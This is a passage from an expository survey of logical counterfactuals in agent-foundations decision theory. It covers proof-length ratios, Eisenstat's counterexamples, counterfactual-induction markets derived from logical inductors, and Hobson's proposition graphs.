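| φ | 600 | 1,200 | 2/3 |
| φ and θ | 1,000 | 1,200 | 6/11 |
| φ and not θ | 1,200 | at least 400 | at least 1/4 |

The negation in the last row is "if φ then θ", which follows from θ and so has a proof of about 400 symbols. The last two statements exclude each other and together cover every case in which φ could be true. Their ratios should therefore add up to 2/3, but the sum is at least 6/11 + 1/4, or about 0.80.

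A commenter noticed that when φ and ψ have a simple logical connection, its direction affects whether the values are additive. If ψ has a short proof from φ, then "φ and not ψ" is easy to refute and gets a negligible ratio, while "φ and ψ" gets about the same ratio as φ, so the equation holds. A short proof of φ from ψ does not have this effect. The connection here is of this second kind, since φ follows at once from "φ and θ".

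The excess can be far greater with more than two possibilities. Suppose U() returns a whole number from 0 to 10, and the axioms can prove or refute any particular payoff only through the contradiction. Each of the eleven statements "U() = 0", "U() = 1" and so on then has a ratio of about 1/2. An agent that multiplied each payoff by its ratio and added the results would expect 27.5, even though the payoff is never more than 10. To calculate an expected payoff, it would first have to rescale the ratios to add up to 1.

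LaVictoire didn't know whether this failure could undermine the conjecture he wanted to base on the ratio. The conjecture uses only high values of the ratio, so whether two different payoffs can both have high values matters more.

### Two payoffs for the same action

A commenter on his post proved that they can't. Suppose S includes the supposition that the agent takes a certain action, and u and u′ are different numbers. Proofs of "U() = u", "U() = u′" and "u ≠ u′" together make a contradiction, so

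d(U() = u) + d(U() = u′) + d(u ≠ u′) ≥ N

If u ≠ u′ is easy to prove, at least one of the two payoffs therefore needs a proof at least about half as long as the proof of the contradiction. Refuting that payoff takes at most about N symbols, so its ratio is at most about N/(N/2 + N), or 2/3. Two incompatible payoffs therefore can't both have ratios well above 2/3. With N = 1,000 and a 10-symbol proof that u ≠ u′, the exact limit is 2,000/2,990, or about 0.67.

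The limit is even lower. A proof of "U() = u′" becomes a refutation of "U() = u" once we add a proof that u ≠ u′. So if both payoffs have proofs of about 500 symbols and the added proof takes about 10, both also have refutations of about 510, and their ratios are close to 1/2. In general, the ratios of two incompatible payoffs add up to at most about 1 + d(u ≠ u′)/N. In this example, the smaller ratio can't be above 0.505.

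The condition about u ≠ u′ matters because a program's payoff may be the result of a long calculation. If u is the number of primes below some enormous bound and u′ is one more than the number of primes below a slightly different bound, proving that they differ could take longer than deriving the contradiction. Both payoffs could then have short proofs and high ratios. This problem doesn't arise for payoffs written as numerals, such as 10 and 0.

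### Adding the consistency of PA

LaVictoire tested the ratio on Eisenstat's first counterexample, in which action 1 yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 otherwise, and the agent takes it only if PA proves that it yields 10. With just PA and "A() = 1" as axioms, the ratio is as wrong as it can be. These axioms are consistent, since PA can't refute "A() = 1", and they prove that U() = 0. The ratio is therefore exactly 1 for a payoff of 0 and exactly 0 for a payoff of 10.

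He proposed including the axioms "that we actually care about". We believe PA is consistent whatever the agent does, so he added Con(PA). The axioms are then PA, Con(PA) and "A() = 1". They contradict each other, because PA with Con(PA) proves that the agent's search fails and that A() returns 2.

A payoff of 10 now has a very short proof: the agent takes action 1, PA is consistent, and the code of U() returns 10 in that case. The shortest proof LaVictoire could find for a payoff of 0 must first prove Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. The theorem is then used to show that the agent returns 2 if PA is consistent, so "A() = 1" implies that PA is inconsistent, and the payoff of 0 follows from the code. If the first proof has 200 symbols and the second has 20,000, the ratio is about 0.99 for a payoff of 10 and about 0.01 for a payoff of 0. LaVictoire acknowledges that he may have missed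 a much shorter proof of the wrong answer. He claims that the same reasoning works for Fallenstein's example.

Making the axioms inconsistent thus gives the answer people expected. The misleading proof still exists, though, and gets a low value only because Gödel's theorem has a fairly long proof. Eisenstat could make the gap in his first counterexample as wide as he liked by raising the limit on the agent's search, but LaVictoire can't do the same because the proof of Gödel's theorem has a fixed length. If the agent stored the theorem as an axiom, most of LaVictoire's gap would disappear.

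### The revised conjecture

Adding Con(PA) is enough for that example, but a universe's payoff could also depend on whether PA with Con(PA) is consistent. LaVictoire therefore uses a series of theories. PA+1 is PA with the axiom that PA is consistent, PA+2 adds the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on up to PA+N. Here N is the number of steps in the series, not the length of a contradiction.

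His revised conjecture, the "revived trolljecture", concerns agents and universes that can be defined by formulas of provability logic, like the modal version of UDT. It claims that, for large enough N, a counterfactual "if A() = a then U() = u" is correct exactly when "U() = u" has a high ratio, given PA+N and "A() = a" as axioms. In particular, it claims that if PA+N has a short proof of "if A() = a then U() = u" and no comparably short proof that A() does not return a, then u is the only payoff for which this is true, and the agent would have received u for action a.

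The reason for the restriction to provability logic is that such an agent's action depends only on what certain theories prove, and the theories in the series eventually settle every question of this kind correctly. Once N is large enough, PA+N proves what A() and U() return. If a is the action the agent takes, adding "A() = a" changes nothing, so the axioms remain consistent and the actual payoff has a ratio of 1. If a is any other action, the axioms are inconsistent and the ratio is needed to select a payoff.

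The revised conjecture is more limited than the first. It describes what an outside observer of the programs should conclude, and LaVictoire made no claim about an agent that uses the ratio to choose. Such an agent would fall outside his framework, because provability logic can express whether a proof exists but not how long it is. He wasn't very confident that the conjecture was true, but he hoped that a counterexample would at least teach people something about logical counterfactuals, or that some improved version of the ratio would be useful. He later added a note at the top of *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* saying that this version fails too.

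### A payoff that depends on an unrelated hard statement

Eisenstat's second counterexample doesn't depend on whether PA is consistent. It starts with an arithmetical statement X such that neither X nor its negation has a proof of fewer than L symbols, even with the extra axiom Sound(PA), which states that whatever PA proves is true. X might be the statement that a certain program has printed an even number of digits after 10¹⁰⁰ steps, if there is no shortcut to finding out. It could also be a statement that these axioms neither prove nor refute.

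With actions numbered as before, the programs are:

```
U():
    if A() = 1:
        if X is true:  return 10
        otherwise:     return 0
    otherwise:  return 5

A():
    if PA proves "if A() = 1 then U() = 10" in fewer than L symbols:
        return 1
    otherwise:  return 2
```

A() returns 2 and U() returns 5. If the agent's search succeeded, the agent would return 1, and the proof it had found would show that U() returns 10. Since U() returns 10 for action 1 only if X is true, this would amount to a fairly short proof of X, and by assumption there isn't one. (Strictly, X has to be hard by a somewhat wider margin than L, because the proof of X would also have to record that the search succeeded.)

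What would U() have returned if the agent had taken action 1? The obvious answer is 10 if X is true and 0 if X is false. An observer who can't settle X should be unsure. But from PA, Sound(PA) and "A() = 1", a few steps lead to a definite answer:

1. A() = 1. This is the supposition.
2. PA proves "if A() = 1 then U() = 10". The agent returns 1 only if it finds such a proof.
3. If A() = 1, then U() = 10. Whatever PA proves is true, by Sound(PA).
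4. So U() = 10.

None of these steps uses the content of X, so the proof is equally short whether X is true, false or undecidable. Its length barely depends on L, because L only has to be written down in the proof.

A proof that U() = 0 would have to be much longer. The code of U() returns 0 for action 1 only if X is false, so a short proof of a payoff of 0 would give a short proof of ¬X. Eisenstat's argument is not fully rigorous here, because the axioms are inconsistent and therefore prove ¬X. But if X is unrelated to the decision, there is no apparent reason why supposing "A() = 1" would make ¬X easy to prove. The proof that U() = 0 should therefore take at least about L symbols. If L is 10,000 and the four-step proof takes 300 symbols, the ratio for a payoff of 10 is about 0.97.

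This answer is right when X is true, though for a doubtful reason, and wrong when X is false. In that case, a program that returned 1 in this universe would get nothing, yet the ratio strongly supports the claim that A() would have received 10. The ratio also supports the claim that X would have been true, which means that a computation of 10¹⁰⁰ steps would have ended differently if an unrelated agent had made another choice.

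Eisenstat later said that his counterexample was not deep, since it is easy to come up with statements that are hard to evaluate. Unlike his first example, it does not need an incompleteness theorem, and storing more theorems would help only if one of them settled X.

### Which version of the conjecture fails

The counterexample refutes a stronger version of LaVictoire's conjecture, in which the added axioms state that the weaker theories are sound. In the revised conjecture, the axioms state only that these theories are consistent. Step 3 uses soundness to infer the conditional from the fact that PA proves it. Consistency alone does not justify this inference, because a consistent theory can prove falsehoods.

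For many choices of X, however, consistency is enough. One example is the statement about the program that runs for 10¹⁰⁰ steps. If A() = 1, then PA proves "if A() = 1 then U() = 10". PA can also check that the search succeeded, so it proves "A() = 1", and therefore that U() = 10 and that X is true. If X were false, a record of the program's run would be a proof in PA that X is false, and PA would be inconsistent. Given Con(PA), X must be true, so U() = 10. This argument is longer than Eisenstat's four steps but still short compared with a large L.

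A defender of the revised conjecture could also argue that these programs fall outside the class that LaVictoire specified, because provability logic can't express a search that stops after L symbols, and X can be any hard statement of arithmetic. The conjecture would then survive as stated, but it would lose most of its interest. LaVictoire chose that class because it made the conjecture precise, and he hoped that something more general would hold if this version did. Any agent that could exist has to limit its search, and most universes contain facts that are hard to compute.

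### Whether the answer is wrong after all

One commenter did not at first accept that this was a counterexample. The commenter thought that if PA is sound and the agent takes action 1, the payoff is clearly 10. The agent would have taken action 1 only if there had been a short proof that it yields 10, so X is true in any situation where the agent takes that action. The commenter saw no problem with the lack of a counterfactual in which the agent takes action 1 and X is false.

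This is a reasonable way to interpret evidence, but it gives odd answers about what an action would lead to. Suppose a cautious skater steps onto a frozen lake only after making sure that the ice will hold. Anyone who sees her skating can conclude that the ice is thick enough. One day she finds the ice too thin and goes home. We would normally say that she would have fallen in if she had stepped onto it. By the commenter's reasoning, she would have been fine, because she steps onto the ice only when it is safe. That would mean her caution did not prevent an accident, and the same argument would apply to any careful person.

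The difficulty is plainer if we leave the agent as it is but change the payoffs, so that action 1 yields 10 when X is false and 0 when X is true. The same four steps show that U() = 10, but now it follows that X is false. So the result of the long computation, if the agent takes action 1, depends on which result has the higher payoff. It is hard to see how both answers could describe what would follow from the action.

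The commenter soon had second thoughts, for a different reason. The first conjecture had failed because a proof worked backwards from the agent's action to the mathematical facts that produced it, as Eisenstat identified in *A counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals*. Step 2 of the proof that U() = 10 does the same. So drawing conclusions about mathematics from one's own decision procedure looked like a general way for counterfactuals to go wrong.

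As an alternative, the commenter considered replacing every copy of the agent's code in U() with the action in question and running the result. For Eisenstat's programs, this correctly gives 10 if X is true and 0 if it is false. But it leaves out algorithms that aren't copies of the agent and still depend on the same mathematical facts, and connecting those to the agent's action seemed to require some backward reasoning after all.

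In the end, the commenter still considered LaVictoire's proposal the best available candidate for an objective account of counterfactuals, and returned to the view that its answer in Eisenstat's example is intuitively correct. The example resembles the cases that the commenter wanted to preserve. The agent returns 1 only if it finds a proof that would establish X, and U() returns 10 for that action only if X is true, so both programs depend on X much as two related agents might depend on one theorem. Anyone who wants the supposition "A() = 1" to carry over to a second agent that also looks for a short proof of X has to explain why the supposition may change whether X has a short proof but not whether X is true.

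## Prices for statements in impossible worlds

LaVictoire's ratio would be hard for an agent to use. It depends on the shortest proofs, which an agent with limited time may never find, and its values for mutually exclusive statements can add up to far more than 1. *Counterfactual Induction*, a later forum post, replaces the ratio with prices from a market in which traders bet on what holds in an impossible world. The prices improve as a search finds more proofs. The market is a variant of one that Garrabrant and others at MIRI designed for ordinary mathematical statements.

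### A market that no trader can exploit

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) assigns probabilities to statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted, and treats those probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 70 cents means a probability of 0.7. The reasoner announces prices every day and has to buy and sell shares at them.

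On day n, the reasoner might have a list of every theorem that PA can prove in at most n characters. Traders are programs that look at the prices so far and place orders, trying to profit before the proofs come in. Each trader's running time on day n must be at most polynomial in n.

Shares also need a value before anyone knows which sentences are true. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore value them under every assignment of true and false to sentences that obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the theorems listed so far. A trader exploits the market if the trader's net worth, across all days and all these assignments, has a lower limit but no upper limit. A logical inductor is a market that no efficiently computable trader exploits.

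Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents forever. A trader could buy one share a day, risk a limited sum until the theorem appeared on the list, and gain 50 cents every day after that. Traders can also profit from sentences that PA never proves. Suppose PA proves "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ, and a share of φ costs 20 cents and a share of ψ costs 30. Ten shares of each cost $5. Once "φ or ψ" is on the list, every remaining assignment makes at least one of the two true, so the twenty shares together are worth at least $10.

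A trader's orders have to vary continuously with the prices. Otherwise, traders could buy a sentence such as "my price today is below 50 cents" at any price below 50 cents and sell it at any other price, and no price would balance the orders. If the orders are continuous, a trader who buys at low prices and sells at high ones will neither buy nor sell at some price in between. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a continuous map from a solid ball to itself leaves at least one point where it is. Fletcher (2017), in *Existence Proof of Logical Inductor*, explains how the theorem yields a market that a particular trader with continuous orders cannot exploit. The full algorithm combines all efficiently computable traders into one and uses this result every day.

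The algorithm is far too slow for practical use, but Garrabrant and colleagues prove that its prices converge over time and that the limiting prices form a consistent probability distribution. They also prove that if the digits of π are hard to predict, the algorithm learns to give a probability of about 10 per cent to "the nth digit of π is a 7" for large n.

### Suppositions whose price falls to zero

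A logical inductor also learns patterns long before it has the proofs. For any sequence of refutable sentences that a program can write out quickly, the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches zero, however long its refutation is. If the price were above some fixed positive amount on infinitely many days, a trader could keep profiting by selling shares on those days and waiting for the refutations. Garrabrant and colleagues call this property provability induction.

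Provability induction is a problem for counterfactuals. Suppose an agent faces a series of decision problems and returns 1 in all of them, deliberating longer each time. The sentence "the agent returns 2 in problem n" is then always false, and its shortest refutation might grow from hundreds of symbols to billions. Under Garrabrant's 2015 conjecture, a long refutation makes a supposition informative, but a logical inductor still gives the supposition a price near zero.

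The inductor's conditional price for φ given ψ is the price of "φ and ψ" divided by the price of ψ, capped at 1. Garrabrant and colleagues need the cap because "φ and ψ" can have a higher price than ψ. In their example, "φ and ψ" costs 12 cents on day 17 and ψ costs 1 cent, so the conditional probability would otherwise be 1,200 per cent. *Counterfactual Induction*'s main reason for not using conditional prices is that traders can distort them very cheaply when the supposition, ψ, has a low price. Suppose ψ costs a tenth of a cent and "φ and ψ" costs half as much, so the conditional price is 0.5. A trader who pushes up the price of "φ and ψ" by 0.04 cents raises the conditional price to 0.9, and risks losing less than a tenth of a cent on each share.

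The conditional prices given ψ provably form a logical inductor for the axioms with ψ added, but this guarantees nothing when the axioms refute ψ. The list of theorems then eventually contains a contradiction, and from that point no assignment of true and false agrees with the list. A trader can make no further gains that count as exploitation, so any prices satisfy the criterion.

Garrabrant and colleagues leave open the problem of giving sensible answers to questions about what would follow if a true mathematical statement were false. In 1993, a mathematician who was asked what would follow if Fermat's Last Theorem were false would have said that some elliptic curves would not be modular. After the theorem was proved in 1994, one could answer that 1 would equal 2, since anything follows from a contradiction, but Garrabrant and colleagues find the first kind of answer more reasonable.

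*Counterfactual Induction* also argues that conditional probability gets the order of reasoning wrong. Someone who wonders how a lumber shortage in Estonia would affect the price of pencils imagines the shortage and asks what happens to pencils, rather than estimating the probability of both events and dividing by the probability of the shortage. So the post treats prices within a supposed world as basic instead of calculating them from other prices. Benson-Tilsen sketches another inductor that avoids the division. It gives the traders a possible action as input and produces a separate prediction for each action.

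### From the shortest contradiction to a value

Traders in the ordinary market trade shares in φ that pay $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise. In an impossible world, a share in φ has to pay an amount between $0 and $1 that reflects how well φ fits that world.

Let A, without brackets, be a finite set of statements that describes the world, such as some axioms of arithmetic together with "A() = 2". Let c(A) be the length of the shortest contradiction from A, and c(A, φ) the length of the shortest one after adding φ. *Counterfactual Induction* starts from the obvious candidate for the value of φ:

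V_A(φ) = c(A, φ) / c(A)

If A leads to a contradiction after 1,000 symbols, and A and φ together lead to one after 100, then φ has a value of 0.1. If A is consistent but refutes φ, the denominator is infinite, so φ correctly has a value of 0.

Statements that have no bearing on the contradiction cause a problem. Adding Goldbach's conjecture to A might not shorten the proof of the contradiction, and adding its negation might not either. Both would then have a value of 1, but the values of a statement and its negation should add up to 1.

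This also removes the traders' incentive to correct unstable prices. A trader who bets against a statement collects its price and pays out its value. Suppose φ costs 0.7 one day, and on a later day φ costs 0.4 and ¬φ costs 0.6. A trader who bets against φ on the first day and against ¬φ on the later day collects 1.3. The trader keeps 0.3 if the two values add up to 1, but loses 0.7 if both are 1. Nobody can then profit from the swings, so the prices don't have to settle.

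The formula is also undefined when A and φ are consistent together, because it divides infinity by infinity. Every theorem of a consistent A therefore has no value.

The post therefore keeps the fraction only as an upper limit on the value and separately requires the values of φ and ¬φ to add up to 1. Both requirements can hold only if the two upper limits add up to at least 1. A convention for counting length ensures this by treating a proof by cases as no longer than its cases combined. If A and φ lead to a contradiction in L symbols, and A and ψ do so in L′, then A and "φ or ψ" count as leading to one in L + L′.

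Long statements cause another problem. Let φ and ψ be enormously long statements that are equivalent given A by propositional logic, which covers only the rules for words such as "and", "or" and "not". If A leads to a contradiction long before anyone could write down the proof of their equivalence, the proof lengths don't force them to have the same value. φ might have a value of 0.1 and ψ a value of 0.9, which leaves 0.1 for ¬ψ. But for its prices to resemble probabilities, the market should give both statements the same price, p. A trader who bets against φ and against ¬ψ then collects p + (1 − p) = 1 and pays out only 0.2. The post rules this out by requiring equivalent statements to have equal values.

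That requirement conflicts with the denominator. Suppose ψ is equivalent to ¬φ given A, but proving this takes 800 symbols. Adding either φ or ψ to A leads to a contradiction in 100 symbols. The shortest contradiction from A alone combines those two proofs with the proof of equivalence, so it takes 1,000 symbols. The upper limits for φ and ψ are then 0.1 each, but their values have to add up to 1.

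The solution is to add to A any one statement that follows from it by propositional logic, without counting the length of its proof, and to use the shortest contradiction that results. Here, adding "φ or ψ" gives a contradiction in 200 symbols. The upper limits become 1/2 each, so the values can now add up to 1.

### The five conditions

The finished definition does not give a formula for V_A. It allows any function from sentences to numbers between 0 and 1 that meets five conditions:

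1. Upper bound: V_A(φ) ≤ c(A, φ) / t(A), where t(A) is the smallest value of c(A, τ) for any τ that follows from A by propositional logic.
2. Propositional equivalence: V_A(φ) = V_A(ψ) if φ and ψ are equivalent given A by propositional logic.
3. Excluded middle: V_A(φ) + V_A(¬φ) = 1.
4. Unitarity: V_A(A) = 1, where the A in brackets joins all the statements in A with "and".
5. Subadditivity: V_A(φ or ψ) ≤ V_A(φ) + V_A(ψ).

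The last condition matches the convention about proofs by cases. Refuting "φ or ψ" is never harder than refuting φ and ψ separately, and it may be easier.

For a consistent A, these conditions give the usual values of 0 for a statement that A refutes and, by excluded middle, 1 for a statement that A proves. Proof length does not limit the values of statements that A leaves undecided.

For an inconsistent A, the conditions usually allow a range of values for a statement. Suppose t(A) is 1,000 and φ has a 100-symbol proof from A. Adding ¬φ to A then leads to a contradiction after about 100 symbols, so ¬φ has a value of at most 0.1 and φ a value of at least 0.9. LaVictoire's ratio gives almost the same figure. For a statement unrelated to the contradiction, his ratio gives 1/2, but the first condition allows any value from 0 to 1. A trader's bet can therefore have many possible values, as it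 does in the ordinary market before the proofs arrive.

The five conditions in *Counterfactual Induction* cannot all be met if A contradicts itself by propositional logic alone, because "false" then follows from A and would need the values 0 and 1 at once. For every other A, the author was "pretty sure" that some function meets all five, but could show this only for the first four, and invited readers to look for counterexamples to the fifth.

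### Objections to the denominator

"Follows from A by propositional logic" means that A implies the statement using only the rules of propositional logic. An A that implies 1 = 2 through a long piece of arithmetic doesn't imply it by those rules alone, so its denominator need not be small. One reader took the phrase to allow any kind of proof. Under that interpretation, an inconsistent A proves everything, including a plain contradiction, and adding that contradiction to A would make the denominator tiny and the upper bound useless. The author first agreed with the reader's interpretation, then saw the misunderstanding and corrected it.

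A commenter also pointed out that the fraction is at least 1 for every propositional consequence of A, and exactly 1 only for those that shorten the contradiction the most. Values above 1 did not seem to be what the author wanted. This would be a serious fault if the fraction defined the value, as it originally did. Once the fraction is only an upper bound, a bound above 1 has no effect, since no value may exceed 1. The second and fourth conditions also fix the value of these consequences at exactly 1, because each consequence is equivalent to A given A.

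Another reader asked what happens if φ and ψ each have a short proof from the other. The author answered that if both are hard to refute, each has a high value in the world where the other holds. So neither the values nor the proofs show which statement depends on the other.

### Four events that no probability distribution can price

The same reader asked when the two sides of the fifth condition are equal. For probabilities, they are equal whenever φ and ψ exclude each other. The author replied that for valuations, equality is guaranteed only when one statement is equivalent to the negation of the other.

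Because of this difference, the prices cannot always be probabilities. Suppose that A allows exactly one of four events to happen. Each event has the value 1/2, and so does each statement that one of two or three particular events happens. The statement that one of the four happens has the value 1.

Excluded middle holds because a single event and its negation, the statement that one of the other three happens, each have the value 1/2, and these values add up to 1. The same is true of a statement about two events and its negation, the statement about the other two. Subadditivity holds because the values of any two of these statements add up to 1, and no combination has a higher value. The post assumes that the other conditions hold, which is plausible if the four events are equally unrelated to the contradiction, as four possible payoffs of U() might be.

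Now suppose the market's prices form a probability distribution. The prices of the four events then add up to 1, whatever they are individually. There are also four groups of three events, and their prices add up to 3, because each event belongs to three of the groups. All eight statements have a value of 1/2, so a trader can make these trades:

| Trade | Trader pays | Trader receives | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
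| Buy one share in each single event | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Buy one share in each group of three | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| Bet against each group of three | 2 | 3 | 1 |

The first and last trades are equivalent, since betting that none of three events happens means betting on the fourth. *Counterfactual Induction* describes the winning trade as buying the groups of three, but taken literally, that trade would lose 1. A follow-up, *Counterfactual Induction Algorithm Sketch Fixpoint Proof*, defines every trade in this market as a bet against a statement, and under that definition the trade gains 1.

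The trader doesn't need to know that 1/2 is the right value, because by subadditivity the four events together are worth at least 1 under any valuation that meets the conditions. A trader who buys all four for a total of 1 therefore cannot lose, and gains 1 under the valuation described above. Repeating the trade every day would exploit the market. Pricing each event at 1/2 would remove the profit, but those prices are not probabilities.

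The conditions do prevent two incompatible payoffs from both having high values. If A rules out "φ and ψ" by propositional logic, then "¬φ or ¬ψ" has the value 1. By subadditivity, the values of ¬φ and ¬ψ add up to at least 1, so by excluded middle the values of φ and ψ add up to at most 1. With more than two payoffs, the total can still exceed 1, so an agent would have to rescale the values before calculating an expected payoff, as it would with LaVictoire's ratio.

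### How the market finds its prices

The algorithm in the follow-up post starts with a program that goes through all proofs. Whenever a finite set of statements leads to a contradiction, the program records the length of the proof. It also reports how far it has searched from A and A's propositional consequences without finding a contradiction.

These reports give an upper bound on a value long before anyone knows the true lengths. Suppose the program has found a 100-symbol contradiction from A and φ, but none from A alone within 1,000 symbols. The value of φ is then at most 0.1. If the search from A alone reaches 10,000 symbols without finding one, the bound falls to 0.01. The bound keeps falling towards 0 if A is consistent, and stops falling once the search finds the contradiction if A is inconsistent. An agent can therefore use the market without knowing whether its supposition is false.

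The market assigns a price P_A(φ) to every sentence φ in every world A that is consistent under propositional logic. The prices must satisfy the last three conditions and also monotonicity, which means that if φ implies ψ by propositional logic given A, then the price of ψ is at least the price of φ. Valuations need not satisfy monotonicity. A short statement may be easy to refute while a very long statement that implies it is hard to refute, because proving the implication takes so many symbols.

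Traders are again programs that run in polynomial time and respond continuously to prices. A bet against φ in world A gains P_A(φ) − V_A(φ). Traders need no other kind of bet, because betting against ¬φ has the same effect as buying φ.

To keep traders within a budget, the algorithm has to calculate the most each trader could lose. In the ordinary market it can check a finite number of true-or-false assignments, but here the values may be any numbers that meet the conditions. The conditions on the finitely many relevant sentences are linear equations and inequalities, and a trader's gain is a linear function of the values, so finding the worst case is a standard linear optimisation problem.

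The main theorem states that, for any continuous strategy of all the traders combined, there are prices at which the combined trader gains nothing under any valuation that satisfies conditions 2 to 5. Its proof uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, an extension of Brouwer's in which each point leads to a whole set of points and some point belongs to its own set. The argument runs as follows:

1. Start with any permitted prices and see which bets the combined trader places at those prices.
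2. Find all permitted prices that make the total price of the statements in those bets as low as possible.
3. By Kakutani's theorem, some prices P are among the results of their own step 2. At these prices, the statements that the trader bets against are already as cheap as any permitted prices could make them.
4. The trader's gain is the total price of these statements minus their total value. No valuation that satisfies the same conditions as the prices can make their total value lower than their total price, so the gain is never positive.

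The strategy is continuous, so prices close to P allow at most a tiny gain. A computer can find such prices by trying one set after another.

Step 4 covers only valuations that satisfy monotonicity. For any other valuation, a further lemma shows that there is a monotone one that is nowhere higher. The trader bets against statements, so it gains at least as much under the lower valuation. By step 4 it gains nothing there, so it gains nothing under the original either. The lower valuation is constructed by alternating two operations. The first replaces the value of each statement with the lowest value of any statement it implies, which makes the valuation monotone but may violate excluded middle. The second reduces values until subadditivity prevents any further reduction, which restores excluded middle but may break monotonicity. Both operations only lower values, so the values approach a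 limit, and the limit satisfies both monotonicity and excluded middle.

Proof lengths matter only in the budget calculation, not in the theorem. That calculation considers valuations that also obey the upper bounds found so far. The follow-up post still assumes that such valuations exist, but the lemma's method may be enough to prove that they do. The first step is to give each group of equivalent statements the lowest upper bound of any of its members, cap the bounds at 1, and set the bound for "false" to 0. The convention about proofs by cases makes these bounds subadditive, and the choice of denominator makes the bound for A exactly 1. Lowering the bounds by the same two steps as in the lemma should then produce a valuation that meets all five conditions, at least for statements built from finitely many basic sentences.

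The follow-up post shows only that suitable prices exist and leaves the market's other properties for later. Existing theorems show that an ordinary logical inductor converges and that it learns patterns before they are proved. The new market would need its own versions of these theorems.

Even with such theorems, the prices would reflect the same proofs that led to wrong answers in the earlier proposals. In Eisenstat's first counterexample, the wrong payoff of 0 still has a value of exactly 1. In his second, a payoff of 10 still has a value close to 1 even if the unrelated statement X is false. A trader who knew that X was false and bet against that payoff would lose money, because shares in this market pay according to the lengths of contradictions.

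## Distance between statements in a graph of equivalent sentences

The proposals so far all measure how hard it is to prove something from a set of axioms. Donald Hobson's series of forum posts *Logical Counterfactuals and Proposition graphs* (2019) starts from the more general question of how far apart any two sentences are. Hobson rebuilds logic in terms of "similar or different" instead of true or false, and hopes to base logical counterfactuals on the result.

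### Proofs as paths

In an ordinary proof, each new line follows from one or more earlier lines. Hobson's rules instead replace an expression with an equivalent one. They work in both directions and anywhere inside a sentence. With ⊤ for "true" and ⊥ for "false", six of his ten rules for propositional logic are:

- α ≡ ¬¬α
- ¬α ∧ ¬β ≡ ¬(α ∨ β)
- α ∧ ⊤ ≡ α
- ¬α ∨ α ≡ ⊤
- ⊥ ∧ α ≡ ⊥
- α ≡ α ∧ α

The other four define ⊥ as ¬⊤ and allow the usual reordering, regrouping and multiplying out.

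Every possible sentence can be treated as a node in a graph, with an edge between two sentences wherever a single use of a rule turns one into the other. Two sentences are provably equivalent if a path connects them. A proof of a sentence is a path between it and ⊤, and a refutation is a path between it and ⊥. Hobson compares looking for a proof to finding a way through an infinite maze.

Take the sentence "p and not-p are not both true". Four steps lead from it to ⊤:

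1. ¬(p ∧ ¬p) becomes ¬(¬¬p ∧ ¬p), by the first rule.
2. This becomes ¬¬(¬p ∨ p), by the second rule.
3. This becomes ¬p ∨ p, by the first rule again.
4. This becomes ⊤, by the fourth rule.

Hobson's example is "if p, then if q then p", one of the standard axioms of propositional logic. He gets from it to ⊤ in 12 steps if we count every use of a rule.

Hobson shows how to turn any ordinary proof into a path by collecting its lines in one long conjunction. The path starts at ⊤. To add an axiom, it adds "and ⊤" to the conjunction and turns the new ⊤ into the axiom. To draw a conclusion, it turns "α and (if α then β)" into "α and β". Every step has to be reversible, so the path can't just drop the lines that led to the final one. It copies the final line, then reverses the earlier steps until the rest of the conjunction is ⊤, which can be removed.

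### What distance adds to proof length

The length of the shortest path between two sentences measures the distance between them even when neither has a proof. For example, "p and q" is one step from "q and p", although neither can be proved by logic alone.

If φ implies ψ, the graph contains a path from φ to "φ and ψ". When φ is false and d steps from ⊥, such a path exists for every ψ. It goes from φ to ⊥ in d steps, from ⊥ to "⊥ and ψ" in one step, and from there to "φ and ψ" in another d. This path of 2d + 1 steps corresponds to the principle of explosion. A path from φ to "φ and ψ" that is much shorter than d can't pass through ⊥, which is the idea behind Garrabrant's conjecture.

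Another way to suppose φ is to add φ ≡ ⊤ as a rule. If φ is refutable, this connects ⊤ to ⊥, and so every sentence to every other, because α can be rewritten as "α and ⊤", then "α and ⊥", and then ⊥. Sentences now differ only in their distances, which behave like the proof lengths in LaVictoire's ratio. If ⊤ and ⊥ are 1,000 steps apart, a sentence 10 steps from ⊤ is at least 990 from ⊥, and a sentence unrelated to the contradiction is about 1,000 from each.

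It seems natural to call the first sentence nearly true and the second one half-true. Hobson wants a more continuous version of proof length like this, in which sentences can be partly true, but he gives no formula for the degree of truth. An obvious candidate is the same ratio with path lengths in place of proof lengths. It would probably still fail in Eisenstat's second counterexample, because the short proof of the wrong payoff also gives a fairly short path.

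Hobson doesn't say how long an edge is. If every edge has length 1, infinitely many sentences are at distance 1 from ⊤, because one step turns ⊤ into ¬α ∨ α for any α, however long. An agent then can't list all the sentences within distance n of ⊤, just as it can't list all proofs of n lines. Making an edge longer when it involves more symbols would solve this.

### Adding numbers and quantifiers

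To extend the graph to first-order theories such as PA, Hobson gives every expression a type. The number 3 and the sentence "3 < 7" have different types, so neither can take the other's place in an expression. A theory of whole numbers then needs further rules such as these, with S for the next number as before:

- Sα < Sβ ≡ α < β
- α < 0 ≡ ⊥
- 0 < Sα ≡ ⊤

"1 < 2" is S0 < SS0 in this notation. The first rule turns it into 0 < S0, and the third turns that into ⊤. Substitution also takes steps. To substitute 5 for X in 3 + X, we first split the task into a substitution in 3 and a substitution in X, then carry out each one.

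For general statements, Hobson adds the rule that "for all X, ⊤" is equivalent to ⊤. A path can go from ⊤ to "for all X, ⊤" and then turn the inner ⊤ into a statement about X, as long as the steps don't depend on which number X is. He believes his rules, or similar ones, produce all of first-order logic, but he hasn't proved it.

He does outline a proof of a more general result, that a graph with finitely many kinds of rules can reproduce any proof system whose proofs a computer can check. The rules encode a sentence as a string of binary digits, put an arbitrary second string next to it, and simulate a Turing machine, a simple idealised computer. If the second string contains another sentence and a valid proof that the two sentences are equivalent, the machine produces a success symbol. Further rules then decode the second sentence.

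This construction establishes which sentences are connected, but it makes distances harder to interpret. Each step of the machine is an edge, so the distance between two sentences depends partly on how many steps the machine takes to check proofs.

### When two theories are the same

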